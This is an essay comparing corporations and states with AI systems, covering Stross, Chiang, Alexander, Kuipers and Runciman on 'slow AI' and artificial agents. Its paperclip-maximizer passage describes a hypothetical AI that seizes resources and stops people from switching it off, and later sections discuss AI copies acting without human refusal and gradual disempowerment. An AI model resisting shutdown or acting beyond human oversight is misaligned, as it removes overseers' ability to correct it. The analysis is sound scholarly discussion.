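AI could remove the company's dependence on households for labour. Montévil and Mossio were writing about cells, and this example applies their definitions to an invented case. Suppose the water company replaces its clerks with AI models rented from a supplier, which runs them in its own data centre. A model can't change a bearing, so the company also buys repair robots, which rented models direct.

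A trained model fits the definition of a constraint rather well. It channels a process, such as turning meter readings into bills, and remains unchanged afterwards unless the supplier retrains it on each task.

| What needs renewing | With human staff | With rented AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pumps | The company's crew | The company's robots, directed by rented models |
| Whoever does the repairs | Households, using wages | Robots repair one another with bought parts, and the supplier maintains the models |
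| General skills | Schools, earlier employers and training | The supplier, by training new models |
| Knowledge of this particular network | Files and the crew's memory | Files and repair logs that the company keeps |
| Energy for the work | Food for the staff | Power for the robots and for the supplier's data centre |

Some of what the company depends on moves inside it. One robot can replace another's worn joint in the company's workshop, whereas a human fitter recovers from a knee injury at home. Repair logs record which valves stick, so the company no longer loses that knowledge when somebody retires. Payroll and recruitment disappear, and a purchasing system pays the supplier instead.

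Other dependencies move to the supplier and the firms behind it. The company can't retrain the model, make the chips it runs on or restore power to a distant data centre. It also loses some protection against sudden failure, because a supplier that ends the contract can withdraw the entire staff in a minute, whereas thirty fitters rarely resign on the same day and most would probably turn up for a while if their wages were late.

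For closure, the company must also help to maintain the model. It pays a fee, but if it is one customer among thousands, the supplier would keep the model running without it. Similarly, Montévil and Mossio argue that a single cell in our bodies usually contributes too little to count as a constraint on the whole body, although many cells together do. By the same reasoning, the customers together may maintain the model, but the water company alone does not.

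The rented model is therefore like oxygen, useful to the company but not one of its functional parts. The human crew was closer to being a functional part, because the company recruited it, trained it and kept it together. A company that switched to rented AI would depend less on households but would also have less closure.

The result changes if the company has its own copy of the model and runs it on its own computers. Robots can then replace failed machines, backups can replace damaged copies of the model, and income from water pays for the electricity. The model helps maintain the company, which maintains the model, much as the heart and the body maintain each other. The company would still have to buy chips and spare parts, but it would do more to maintain its staff than any employer of human beings does.

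A water company is unlikely to make its own chips, but a group of firms might close the loop together. Suppose a chip maker, a power company, a robot manufacturer and a model developer all used AI and robots to do their work, and bought what they needed from one another. By the rule about the largest set, the self-maintaining system would then be the group, not any one firm. Households would no longer supply the group's workers, but they would remain part of the loop as long as the group's income came from them.

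## Corporations as slow AI, 2010 to 2018

A company that replaces its staff with AI becomes, at least in part, an AI system. Several writers have argued that companies with human staff are already slow AI systems.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener made an early version of the comparison in 1950, in a book on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He discussed a French friar's idea of a machine that would help govern a country by calculating how its people would probably behave. Wiener thought the machine itself was less dangerous than the people who might use it to control others. He extended the warning to armies, bureaus and corporations, which he called "machines of flesh and blood", arguing that people used as cogs in an organization are parts of a machine.

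Wiener compared both machines and large organizations to the monkey's paw, a charm in a short story by W. W. Jacobs. A father wishes on it for two hundred pounds and gets the money as compensation for his son's death at a factory. A machine that can't learn will follow its instructions just as literally, and Wiener thought a large organization could be as dangerous. He worried that people would ask for the wrong thing, and didn't suggest that machines or organizations have aims of their own.

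In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi proposed that the singularity had already happened. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology improves so fast that nobody can predict what comes next, usually because machines have begun to improve themselves. In his view, it was the industrial revolution, and it was over by the end of 1918. It had brought unpredictable technical change, transformed human life, and created vast, inhuman systems for processing information, which we call markets and bureaucracies.

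Shalizi introduced this as a "semi-crank pet notion". He wrote that these systems have a "drive" to expand, but rejected "agenda" and "purpose" as too human for things that constantly calculate but aren't intelligent in the way we are. He is therefore claiming self-perpetuation only in the weak sense, which doesn't require an organization to have aims. He has since extended the comparison to large language models, treating markets and bureaucracies as their older relatives.

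### Kuipers and the textbook definition of an agent

The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) called corporations intelligent in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*. (He is not the Kuipers who reviewed studies of agency closures.) He starts from the definition in a leading AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, where an agent is anything we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A robot might use cameras and motors. The printing company could be said to perceive through its order book and the staff who answer its phones, and to act through its presses and delivery drivers.

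Kuipers adds that an intelligent agent must hold knowledge and draw conclusions from it. A corporation keeps some of its knowledge in databases and memos, but most of it is in its members' minds and skills. Some of its reasoning follows fixed business procedures. In other cases, one person makes a decision, and colleagues check it against the corporation's goals before anyone acts.

The textbook definition of an agent is so broad that a thermostat also qualifies, because it has a sensor and can switch on a boiler. To show that a corporation is an agent distinct from its members, Kuipers cites Apple's removal of its co-founder Steve Jobs in 1985. He argues that this would have been impossible if Apple and Jobs had been the same agent.

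That is true, but a tennis club can also expel its founder, and we would explain it by how the other members voted. Kuipers accepts that we can see Jobs's removal as politics among Apple's senior managers, but he thinks this politics was also how Apple made its decision, much as neurons that excite and inhibit one another settle on a single response. Both descriptions fit what happened, so we can't use the example to decide which is better. It does show that even a founder may not control a large company. Kuipers limits his claim to large, persistent organizations because he thinks a tiny corporation's agency is effectively that of its creators.

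He also claims that corporations have a survival drive. A robot's designer may or may not give it one, but corporations compete, and those that are bad at surviving disappear. But selection can make large reserves common among old firms without giving any of them a drive to survive. The hazard rate of listed companies is also roughly flat with age, which does not suggest that they get better at surviving as they get older.

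Kuipers argues that increasing "shareholder value" really means increasing the corporation's own assets and power, and that a corporation must persuade its shareholders not to cash out. This is only partly right. A shareholder who sells on the stock market gets the money from the buyer, so the company keeps its assets. Dividends and share buybacks do take money out of a company, but many companies regularly pay for both, which is hard to explain if their real aim is to accumulate wealth.

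### Stross and the paperclip maximizer

Charles Stross gave the best-known version of the argument in December 2017 at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Leipzig. He built it around the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had popularized.

Suppose someone gives a very capable AI a single goal, to make as many paperclips as possible. It can improve itself, but it can't change the goal. It takes all the metal it can reach, because more metal means more paperclips, and it stops people from switching it off, because that would end production. It doesn't have to hate anyone to do this, since its goal gives no weight to human welfare.

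Stross, in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, argues that we already live with such systems, which are the "very old, very slow" AIs we call corporations. He dates their invention to some time between 1553 and 1844, the year of the British Act that let companies register. His argument has six steps:

1. A corporation is a legal person that has goals and acts on them.
2. Its members are replaceable, like the cells of a body. It keeps an employee only as long as software can't do the job more efficiently, and it can drop even a chief executive who damages it.
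3. Whatever it sells, it also has the implicit goal of generating revenue. If it doesn't make money, it goes bust or a bigger company swallows it.
4. It usually gets revenue by pursuing its official goal, but sometimes it reshapes the law and its surroundings so that money flows in regardless.
5. Governments use regulators to prevent this, but industries capture the regulators, and the law changes too slowly.
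6. The history of corporations can therefore show us how newer, computerized AI is likely to behave.

The first step infers goals from legal personality too quickly, since a dormant company is a legal person but pursues no goals. Stross illustrates the second step with the film producer Harvey Weinstein, whose company had dismissed him that autumn. It filed for bankruptcy the following March. A corporation can legally replace anyone, but it may not survive the replacement or the scandal that made it necessary.

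An audience member asked Stross whether he meant that corporations are literally AIs. "Almost literally," he answered, and compared a corporation to the Chinese room. In this thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook. Searle used it to argue that a computer could give the right answers without understanding anything. Stross instead took it to show that it makes little difference whether software or a person following rules produces the output.

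Stross's comparison of a company to Searle's Chinese room resembles List's view that agency doesn't depend on what a system's parts are made of. But a company is less like the Chinese room than Stross suggests. The man in the room doesn't know what the messages say, while a bank clerk who processes a fraudulent loan may understand it and can refuse or call a journalist.

### What cars did to their surroundings

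Stross's main example of the fourth step is the car. Cars need petrol stations, pipelines and access to oil, and he connects the need for oil to the presence of armies in the Middle East. Cars also lead to jaywalking laws and to suburbs too spread out for buses and trams to work well. Car companies hire lobbyists to keep the law on their side, and pay bribes when they can. Stross notes that road accidents kill about 1.25 million people a year, and treats these deaths as side effects of the effort to sell cars.

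Stross also cites Ernest Marples, the British transport minister in the 1960s, when the government closed many branch railway lines and built motorways. According to Stross, Marples made a personal fortune from shares in motorway construction. If that is why Marples favoured roads, one man's greed explains the decision without assuming that companies have goals of their own. Lobbying by car companies is better evidence for Stross's argument, because it continues when the managers change.

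Stross accepts that the car industry isn't a pure paperclip maximizer on its own, but he describes it together with the oil, road-building and insurance industries as a "paperclip-maximizing ecosystem". But no board directs all these industries, and their interests conflict. Insurers, for instance, pay for crashes and would like fewer of them. The ecosystem may have enormous effects that nobody planned, but it doesn't need a goal to have them, just as a traffic jam doesn't.

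The car industry didn't always get its way, either. Stross points out that brakes on all four wheels were optional in the 1930s and that seat belts weren't standard in the 1950s. Governments then made car makers produce much safer cars, which the AI in the thought experiment would never have allowed.

### Product, revenue or return to shareholders

Stross calls Tesla a battery maximizer and says that SpaceX maximizes payloads in orbit and SolarCity maximizes solar panels. He then says that all three have an architecture designed to maximize shareholders' returns. A minute later, he says that the goal all corporations share is revenue. These goals can require opposite decisions, as they would if the printing company faced the following choices.

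| Choice | Most printing | Most revenue | Highest return to shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a £100,000 order that will cost £110,000 to print | Yes | Yes | No |
| Raise prices by 20% and lose a tenth of its orders | No | Yes | Yes |
| Accept a rival's offer of twice what the company is worth, knowing the rival will close it | No | No | Yes |

If the argument requires companies to be maximizers, it fails because of these differences, since Stross doesn't say which of the three a company would choose. A weaker claim still holds, which is that every company needs enough money to carry on, whatever else it is trying to do. Stross says revenue is as vital to corporations as breathing is to mammals, but this comparison fits the weaker claim better than his own, because mammals have to breathe but don't try to breathe as much as possible.

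The weaker version is a case of instrumental convergence, since money is useful for almost any goal. It explains why a company lobbies hard when a new law threatens its income, but not why it would keep going after its income was safe, as the paperclip maximizer would. The money can also come from investors. Uber, another of Stross's examples, spent years using investors' money to subsidize its drivers so that it could push competitors out of business.

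Stross himself says later in the lecture that existing AIs have "multiple agendas". They pursue their official goal of profit and new markets, as well as the wishes of whoever is in charge. This is a more realistic picture of a company, but it gives up the single fixed goal that made the paperclip maximizer dangerous.

American law doesn't require companies to pursue a single goal, though many people think it does. They often cite *Dodge v. Ford* (1919), in which the Michigan Supreme Court held that a business corporation exists primarily for its stockholders' profit. In 2010 a Delaware court likewise ruled against the founders of Craigslist, a classified-advertising site, who had protected the company's culture at the expense of a shareholder, eBay.

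But Kuipers points out that courts presume directors act in the company's best interests unless a challenger proves otherwise. In the *Unocal* case of 1985, Delaware's Supreme Court let a board that was resisting a takeover consider the effect on creditors, customers, employees and the community. Kuipers concludes that directors may weigh other interests if they can justify this as serving the shareholders' long-term interests. For example, a company with farmland or coastal property could spend money on fighting climate change.

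Directors who pursue only short-term profit are therefore making a choice. A related case, *Revlon* (1986), also counts against the idea of a survival drive. The same court held that once the sale of a company is inevitable, its directors must stop defending its independence and get the highest price for the shareholders.

### Chiang on fear of AI as projection

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang published a similar comparison less than two weeks before Stross spoke. Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, begins with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is given the task of picking strawberries and ends up covering the planet with strawberry fields. Chiang asks why so many technologists take this scenario seriously when most people find it absurd. He answers that they are used to companies that behave this way. He writes that every technology startup would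 like to grow exponentially and destroy its competitors until it has a monopoly.

Chiang focuses on insight, by which he means the ability to ask whether what you are doing is a good idea. He found it odd that the imagined AIs could solve problems beyond any human but lacked insight, then realized that corporations lack it too. He concedes that they "don't operate autonomously, of course" and that the people in charge presumably have insight. But he thinks capitalism doesn't reward them for using it, and teaches them to accept the market's judgment of what is good. When Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, for example, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings.

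He therefore thinks that the fear of superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, may be sincere but reflects the habits of the people who feel it. In his view, technologists assume that such an AI would stop at nothing because that was their own attitude. He would rather people worried about the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon. Within days, Boing Boing (2017) linked his argument with Stross's lecture and said that technology executives fear the businesses they nominally command and project that fear onto computers.

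### Alexander's reply

In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander accepts half of Chiang's argument. He agrees that corporations and future AIs are both optimizers that can know what people value without caring about it. Everyone at Facebook knows that people enjoy meaningful offline friendships, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge.

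Alexander argues that the resemblance between corporations and AI is not evidence against the danger of AI. Stars resemble fusion power plants because both rely on the same process, but this doesn't mean that nobody will ever build a fusion plant. He also thinks charges of projection are too easy to make. Hollywood celebrities campaign about climate change, and some people in Hollywood have behaved terribly, but their behaviour doesn't change the effects of carbon dioxide. Moreover, Bostrom in Oxford and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the worry about AI before Silicon Valley's executives adopted it.

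Alexander is right that even if Musk fears AI because of how he runs his companies, that doesn't show whether the fear is justified. If anything, the comparison should make us more worried. If companies sometimes go on causing harm that their staff understand, an AI system with no such staff offers little reassurance. The same objection applies to Kuipers, who thought the risks from AI were very small, and to Stross, who ruled out the singularity before turning to corporations. Both may be right that corporations deserve more attention, but the comparison gives no reason to pay less attention to AI.

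Several of Alexander's readers replied that Chiang's real subject was capitalism. On that reading, his criticism of companies can be correct even if AI is dangerous too. Chiang does make one direct argument about AI, which is that superintelligence is such a vague idea that we could just as well imagine a mathematician that spends all its time proving theorems. One reader answered that if he cared only about proving theorems and were powerful enough, he would turn other people's atoms into more brain for himself. This is a good answer to the idea that a harmless-sounding goal makes an AI harmless, but it doesn't address how likely anyone is to build an AI that pursues one goal without limit.

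### How intelligent a corporation is

Yudkowsky's own comparison, *Corporations vs. superintelligences* on Arbital, is more systematic. It warns against assuming that two things are alike because they lie on the same scale. A corporation may be more intelligent than a person in some ways, and a superintelligence would be too, but the superintelligence could still be far more intelligent than the corporation. We therefore have to compare them one ability at a time.

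Arbital describes corporations as superhuman at work that many people can do in parallel. Thousands of engineers can design an airliner that none of them could design alone. A corporation does about as well as a capable person, and sometimes worse, at work that is hard to divide, such as chess. In 1999 the world champion Garry Kasparov won an internet game against tens of thousands of people, who voted on each move with advice from strong young players.

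AISafety.info reaches a similar view using Bostrom's three types of superintelligence: faster thought, better thought, and the combined work of many minds. Corporations come closest to the last type, but Bostrom reserves the term for systems much more powerful than any existing human group.

*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that organizations count as intelligent because we can model them as having preferences and they are very good at satisfying them. The post also reports an objection from the AI researcher Luke Muehlhauser that organizations aren't as versatile as people. For example, a bank that is very good at pricing mortgages usually can't write a novel.

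### Firms and AI systems compared

These comparisons are mostly about how intelligent a corporation is. How dangerous it could become also depends on how it is built, and firms and AI systems are built differently in at least five ways.

| | Firm with human staff | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Limited by how fast people think and meet | Limited by computers, and by any people or physical work it has to wait for |
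| Copying | Must hire and train each new worker | Can run many identical copies if there are enough computers |
| Internal communication | Talk, meetings and documents | Exact copies of files and records, though a model can still misread them |
| Unity of aim | Owners, managers and staff want different things | Copies of a model share the same training, but their goals may be unclear |
| Humans who can refuse | Needed at nearly every step | Needed to supply and supervise it, but not for each task |

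Adding people to a firm doesn't make any of them think faster, and they often spend more time coordinating. Even so, firms have changed faster than the law. Stross notes that the European Union's rule on website cookies appeared in 2011, when websites had been tracking their users by other methods for years. Uber had been operating for eight years when Europe's highest court ruled that it was a taxi service. Some of that delay was political, and a faster legislature would still have had to decide what it wanted. But if regulators struggle to keep up with companies that can act only as fast as their staff, they will find it harder to keep up with systems that can act thousands of times in a day.

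Kuipers observes that corporations are easy to create, and can split, merge and own one another in ways that people can't. In that sense they copy themselves better than people do, but registering a second printing company copies only the legal form. The new company has no press operators, and the old one's best operator can't work in both places at once. An AI developer that has trained one good model can run a thousand copies of it, all with the same skills.

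The difference in communication between firms and AI systems is smaller than it looks. Most of what a firm knows is in its members' heads, as Kuipers says, so much of it never reaches the people who need it. One AI agent can give another its complete record of a task, but agents in separate roles mostly exchange written messages, as office workers do, and can take in only a limited amount at a time. Signals inside a single model are different because they don't have to be put into words.

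The paperclip maximizer complicates the comparison of aims because it is an unrealistic picture of both corporations and AI. A firm's sales manager wants bonuses, its engineers want interesting work, and its owners want dividends. Developers don't usually write a single goal into a modern AI model either. They train it on huge numbers of examples and can't be sure what it will pursue in a situation unlike those examples. Still, a thousand copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake in the same situation, while a thousand employees would probably disagree about what to do.

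The most important difference between a corporation and an AI is probably that a corporation depends on people who can refuse to cooperate. A company that tried to turn the world into paperclips would need miners, drivers and accountants to keep helping it while their own homes disappeared. They would stop long before the end, and so would the shareholders, whose dividends would become worthless. This limits how far a human organization can act against the interests of everyone in it.

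Employees' ability to refuse harmful work is a much weaker protection for people outside the corporation. Tobacco companies, for example, had no trouble finding staff. Employees are also less likely to refuse when each does a small part of the work and nobody sees the whole. An AI system can be trained to refuse harmful tasks, but then a single developer's training determines what every copy will do. If the training fails, all the copies may go along with something that at least a few human employees would have resisted.

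### What Stross doubted in 2017

Stross told his audience in Leipzig that he saw little evidence that human-like, self-directed AI would arrive soon, and that hardly anyone in the field wanted it. The second claim was doubtful at the time, since companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI already said that they wanted to build general AI. Much of the first is now out of date, since by 2026 AI agents could take a goal, plan the steps and work on software for hours with little supervision.

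Stross said that the AI we were getting resembled human intelligence no more than a Boeing 737 resembles a seagull, and today's systems may still be very unlike humans. It is also unclear whether there will be a singularity. AI now helps its developers build better AI, a step that Stross compared to a miracle, but people still direct the research and no runaway improvement has followed.

He was more cautious about AI in general than about particular uses of it. He predicted that in less than a decade almost anyone would be able to fake a realistic video of someone they disliked, and this became possible sooner than he predicted.

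Stross kept his doubts in later talks. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a talk at the University of Edinburgh about AI and the difficulty of predicting the future, he again rejected the singularity and worried instead about opaque systems that encode our prejudices and make decisions that are hard to question. In a Stuttgart talk reported in *Science Fiction Is Not a Manual for the Future* (2023), he argued that old science fiction was leading society in a bad direction. Chiang has also kept to his view. The University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* quotes him as saying that most fears about technology are really fears about how capitalism will use it.

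Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* took from the 2017 lecture the idea that business corporations are our template for thinking about nonhuman intelligence. That was reasonable when there were hardly any capable AI agents to study. Researchers can now observe such agents directly, which gives better evidence than corporate history about how AI behaves, especially where speed or copying matters. Corporate history is still useful for Stross's fifth step, because governments have tried to regulate companies for centuries but have dealt with AI agents for only a few years.

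## David Runciman's account of states and corporations as artificial agents, to 2023

Stross's lecture is mainly about corporations and treats governments mostly as regulators that companies outpace or capture. The political theorist David Runciman, then a professor at Cambridge, began with the state, which he regards as the first modern artificial agent. He took this idea from Thomas Hobbes, who published *Leviathan* in 1651, during the English Civil War.

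### Hobbes's artificial man

Hobbes opens *Leviathan* by comparing animals to watches. If life is only a movement of limbs that starts from some part inside, he asks, why not say that a watch has an artificial life? Hobbes says people can go further and imitate a human being, as they do when they make a state. He then lists the parts of this artificial man: officials are its joints, reward and punishment are its nerves, and its members' riches are its strength. Its business is the people's safety, its sickness is sedition, and its death is civil war.

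None of this explains how a state can sign a treaty when it has no body and, as Hobbes admitted, is "but a word, without substance". Skinner (1999) explains in *Hobbes and the Purely Artificial Person of the State* that Hobbes's solution was representation. For Hobbes, a person is anyone whose words and actions count either as his own or as those of somebody or something he represents. He borrowed this language from the theatre. In *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, for example, the amateur actors can't bring a wall on stage, so a tinker called Snout plays Wall, and what he says counts as Wall's speech.

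Anyone can claim to speak for someone else, so Hobbes also needed a way to tell a real representative from an impostor. He decided that a representative must have authority to act. Skinner traces this idea to Roman law, under which an owner who appointed a captain for his ship could be liable for what the captain did on his behalf.

A state can't appoint its king any more than a wall can appoint Snout, because there is no state until somebody represents it. In Hobbes's account, the future subjects appoint the ruler instead, each agreeing with all the others to accept the decisions of one person or assembly as his own. They become a single person because they have a single representative, even if they go on disagreeing about everything, and a treaty signed by the king counts as signed by the state.

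Hobbes's route to collective action is simpler than List and Pettit's. A king doesn't have to combine his subjects' judgments, so he avoids the discursive dilemma, though a sovereign assembly that votes by majority could face it. But Hobbes's route leaves the state with no beliefs or goals apart from those of the people who rule it or set it up.

### What happens when the king dies

In *Of the Several Kinds of Commonwealth by Institution*, a later chapter of *Leviathan* (Standard Ebooks edition), Hobbes writes that if a king dies and nobody has settled the succession, his subjects lose their only representative. They become a crowd again, and a crowd can't act as one, even to choose a new king. Each person may then defend himself by the sword, which returns them to the war they set up the state to end.

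The artificial man therefore needs an "artificial eternity of life", which Hobbes says people call the right of succession. The current ruler must hold this right, because if some other body may choose the next king, Hobbes reasons, that body was already sovereign. A king can name his heir in a will. If he hasn't, custom decides, and where there is no custom, Hobbes presumes that the king wanted monarchy to continue under one of his children, sons before daughters. A ruling council fills its own vacancies. A democracy doesn't have this problem, because its assembly includes all the people and lasts as long as they do.

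Corporations have a similar arrangement, called perpetual succession. Hobbes adds that a right of succession has to exist before anyone needs it, because once the last representative is dead, nobody has the authority to create it. But the right keeps a state going only if people with armies respect it. Parliament executed Charles I in 1649 and abolished the monarchy, although he had an heir.

### From legal personality to robots

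Runciman has written about Hobbes's artificial person since the 1990s. His first book on the subject covered thinkers from Hobbes to the twentieth-century socialist Harold Laski. *Boy Scouts, Bands of Hope, Football Clubs and Corner Shops*, in the London Review of Books, describes the book's topic as self-governing groups within a state and how far they owe their legal existence to it. According to the New Statesman (2022), Runciman considers *Leviathan* the crucial innovation because it is based on representing everyone in one abstract legal entity.

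In 2000 Runciman published a reply to Skinner, who had called the state a "purely artificial person". Runciman thought it was a person by fiction, in the way Hobbes said a bridge could be. A bridge can't authorize anybody, but its owner can appoint an overseer who acts in its name and has it repaired. Such a fiction can still have large effects, because people pay the state's taxes and fight its wars. Skinner later accepted Runciman's view.

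In December 2017, the same month Stross spoke in Leipzig, Runciman took the idea to NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The abstract of Runciman (2017), *States, corporations, thinking machines*, lists among his interests how robots differ from corporations and markets, and what happens to democracy when people hand decisions to machines. CBMM's *Kinds of intelligence*, the programme for the session, includes him on a panel about whether researchers should prioritise human-like AI.

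He developed the comparison in his book *How Democracy Ends* the following year. An excerpt in The Economist's *The death of democracy and birth of an unknown beast* describes the state as a robot that has no thoughts except those its human parts give it. In Runciman's account, people built the state partly to control other machines, and the machines Hobbes feared most were corporations. Runciman calls corporations another species of robot. They can outlive people and set up further corporations, including shells within shells, so they already do what people fear from robots that copy themselves.

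Runciman argues that corporations can survive almost anything, citing Allianz, Daimler, Deutsche Bank and Siemens, which he says came through the first half of the twentieth century as if nothing had happened. He chose only companies that survived, so his examples don't show how German companies in general fared. He also overstates their continuity, since the Allies split Deutsche Bank into regional banks that merged again only in 1957. He does add that most corporations have very short lives.

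### Machines that act without thinking

Runciman (2023), in *The Handover*, considers several descriptions of Hobbes's state before settling on one. It can't literally be a robot, because nobody can touch it. It might be an algorithm in the way that a recipe is, since we eat what a recipe produces and not the recipe itself. The historian George Dyson had gone further and read Hobbes as describing an artificial mind that pools its members' thoughts, rather like a network of neurons.

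Runciman rejects this last reading. Hobbes never calls the state intelligent, and he thought people tended to be stupider in groups than on their own. He preferred monarchy even though he knew a king might be an idiot, because the machine would work as long as somebody was in charge of it.

Runciman calls the state an artificial agent whose special power is to act on a scale that no human being could match. To show that collective action and collective thought can occur separately, he starts with a management-training exercise in which a team has to cross an imaginary river. The team needs a collective mind to agree on a plan and a collective body to carry it out, using its members as a kind of bridge. Other groups need only one of the two. The migrant labourers who built Qatar's World Cup stadiums supplied the strength while architects made the decisions, and mathematicians can solve a problem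 together without physical work.

Runciman uses "agent" to mean something that can act in the world. This is a much weaker requirement than List's, under which agents must have something like beliefs and goals. A thermostat would qualify, and Runciman uses one as his example of a machine that acts without knowing why. A state could be an agent in his sense even if all the beliefs and goals involved belonged to officials. He thinks something goes on in states and corporations beyond the thoughts and actions of their members, but he leaves open whether it is a mind, a will or "simply a big, clunking fist". His account is therefore little help in deciding whether an organization has aims of its own.

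### Denmark, South Korea and Rome

Runciman distinguishes modern states and corporations from older groups that lasted and could act, such as ancient Rome and the Catholic Church. He says the older groups were not machines, or at least that the modern ones have more in common with smart machines than with them. His reason is that modern states and corporations are replicable, so a blueprint that works in one country can work in another with different people, climate and customs. He argues that Denmark and South Korea are both rich but have little else in common, so something about their institutions must help to explain their wealth.

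British company law illustrates Runciman's point. Once founders could form a company simply by registering it, they no longer had to persuade Parliament or resemble the founders of any earlier company.

But a blueprint copies only part of a company or state. A new company still has to find its own staff, and a new country can adopt a constitution without acquiring honest judges. Runciman acknowledges that copying a state is harder than it looks. North Korea also has a modern state, yet it is poor. According to one reviewer, Runciman's answer is that growth needs a balance between a strong state and an independent civil society, so a country whose state is too dominant stays poor. If that is right, the balance explains South Korea's wealth better than the blueprint does.

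### The First Singularity

Runciman argues that states and corporations already brought about a first singularity, so the one futurists expect would be a Second Singularity. Over the past two centuries, economic growth took off after millennia of near stagnation, life expectancy more than doubled, huge cities appeared, and education and leisure spread well beyond the elite.

Runciman and Cosma Shalizi both place the singularity in the past. Shalizi counted vast bureaucracies and markets among its results, while Runciman counts states and corporations among its causes. The size of the role Runciman gives them varies. He says in one place that they facilitated the change and in another that they remade us.

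The weaker version is easier to defend, especially for corporations. Britain was already industrializing quickly while incorporation was still rare, and most cotton mills belonged to families or partnerships. Incorporated companies built canals and railways, but they can't have started industrialization. The state fits the dates better, since it came first and enforced the mill owners' contracts. But it had existed for more than a century before growth took off, so it wasn't enough by itself.

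Runciman makes a stronger case for a different link between the two singularities, that states and corporations produced the machines that may bring about the second. The American military paid for the research behind the internet. In a public conversation with the journalist Helen Lewis (*Lewis-Runciman transcript*, 2023), he says that states that feel threatened will waste enormous sums on projects that would get a company's boss fired, and that a few of those projects change the world.

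### Why he worries about machines dealing with one another

Runciman thinks that how AI interacts with states and corporations, the artificial agents that already run the world, is as urgent a question as what AI will do to human beings, which is what most people who worry about AI ask. He expects those relationships to decide our fate. An individual has little power over an AI system, but a state can ban it, buy it or give it control of a missile.

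In the Lewis and Runciman conversation, he illustrates the point with nuclear war. A president who presses the button can kill millions only because a whole organization exists to carry out the order. AI could make this worse. Two nuclear powers in a crisis are playing chicken, and each gains by convincing the other that it won't back down. A machine has no qualms, so a state can look more determined by taking people out of the decision. The danger in this example comes from the rivalry between the states that installed the AI, and doesn't depend on the AI rebelling.

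He and Lewis were speaking a few days after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Runciman took this as proof that an organization's internal structure matters as much as the intelligence of its founders or the algorithm in its product. However clever Altman was, he lost his job because a majority of a six-person board had turned against him. But almost all of OpenAI's employees then threatened to leave, and Altman was back within a week, so Runciman gave the written structure too much weight relative to people's ability to refuse to go along with it.

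Runciman fears losing that ability. In *The Handover* he notes that states and corporations have always needed people to do their work, and so have never fully escaped their human origins, but that thinking machines may change this. States, corporations and AI might then cooperate with one another without taking human beings into account. Later writers on "gradual disempowerment" developed a similar worry.

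The worry applies even if these agents have no considerations, which are odd to attribute to agents that needn't think. Suppose a welfare office buys a system to decide claims, and the company that sells it uses the fees to build a better one. The office saves money and the company earns it, so both have reason to continue. The clerks who once noticed that a rule was ruining people have gone, though neither organization has decided to exclude anyone.

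*Leviathan 2.0*, Bryan Appleyard's 2023 review in Engelsberg Ideas, highlights Runciman's most vivid version of this outcome, a comparison with horses. The internal combustion engine made horses almost useless within a few decades, and those that remain mostly take part in human pastimes. Unlike horses, people have votes and bank accounts, which they can still use while states and companies depend on them.

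### How Runciman differs from Stross

Stross doubts that governments can control corporations, but Runciman thinks states have much more power over them. The East India Company fought wars and raised taxes in the eighteenth century, when it was far from certain that states would prevail over corporations. Britain nationalized the company in 1858. When Facebook planned its own currency, the US Treasury stopped it. Even the largest technology companies have no army or currency, so Runciman calls the American state the most powerful robot in the world.

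Runciman did tell Lewis that much of Silicon Valley makes its money by capturing government agencies, which is close to Stross's complaint. The two could also both be right about different things, because a state may be able to crush any one company in an emergency and still lose, year after year, to an industry that helps write the state's rules.

Stross and Runciman disagree more deeply about what is wrong with an artificial agent. Stross's corporation pursues revenue whatever its staff would prefer, so the danger lies in its goal. Runciman's state has no wishes of its own, and the purpose Hobbes gave it, the people's safety, belongs to its designers. Runciman fears enormous power without a conscience, which anyone in charge may misuse and which may keep operating when no one is really in control. Stross's diagnosis suggests giving corporations different goals, while Runciman's suggests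 paying attention to who can give an artificial agent orders and what can stop it.

Stross dwells on the damage corporations do, whereas Runciman thinks the handover has been good on balance. He told Lewis that we are "very lucky" to live among these machines. He thinks they are efficient because they are impersonal, and that rule by personal whim is usually corrupt and dangerous. He objects to Donald Trump for the same reason, because he thinks Trump turns an impersonal state into a personal one. Runciman accepts that modern states have fought the worst wars in history and committed genocide, but he offers no way of weighing those deaths against longer lives elsewhere.

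### What "artificial" means

Eagleton (2023), in *David Runciman's armchair politics*, objects that Runciman never properly defines "artificial", a word the book depends on. He thinks Runciman uses it for anything collective, and then treats anything collective as inhuman. Merion West's *The Handover* also objects that Runciman leaves "robot" and "state" undefined, and that he ignores protest and disobedience by the people inside states.

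Hobbes's theory offers the best reply. A state is an artificial person because it has a representative with authority to act for it, which a crowd or a traffic jam lacks. This distinguishes "artificial" from "collective", but it doesn't show that states are inhuman, because by Hobbes's definition a lawyer who speaks for a client is an artificial person too. For that, Runciman needs the further claim that states and corporations keep working whoever fills the posts. This is largely true of a tax office and much less true of a small workers' cooperative, so artificiality in his sense comes in degrees. He also habitually calls the state a robot after explaining that it isn't one, which hasn't helped his argument.

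### Who handed over what

Eagleton's most serious objection is to the "we" in Runciman's subtitle. Runciman writes that we built states and corporations for our own convenience. Eagleton answers that states served a particular class by opening markets and forcing people into cheap labour. He says the Indians who died under British rule handed nothing over, and calls what happened "a smash-and-grab".

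Runciman does list colonial exploitation and global wars among the horrors that states and corporations have caused. He could also reply that a machine can be real and still have an owner. A state that serves landlords for two centuries, while every individual landlord and official is replaced, is still acting on landlords' behalf. So the objection does little to weaken the claim that states are artificial agents.

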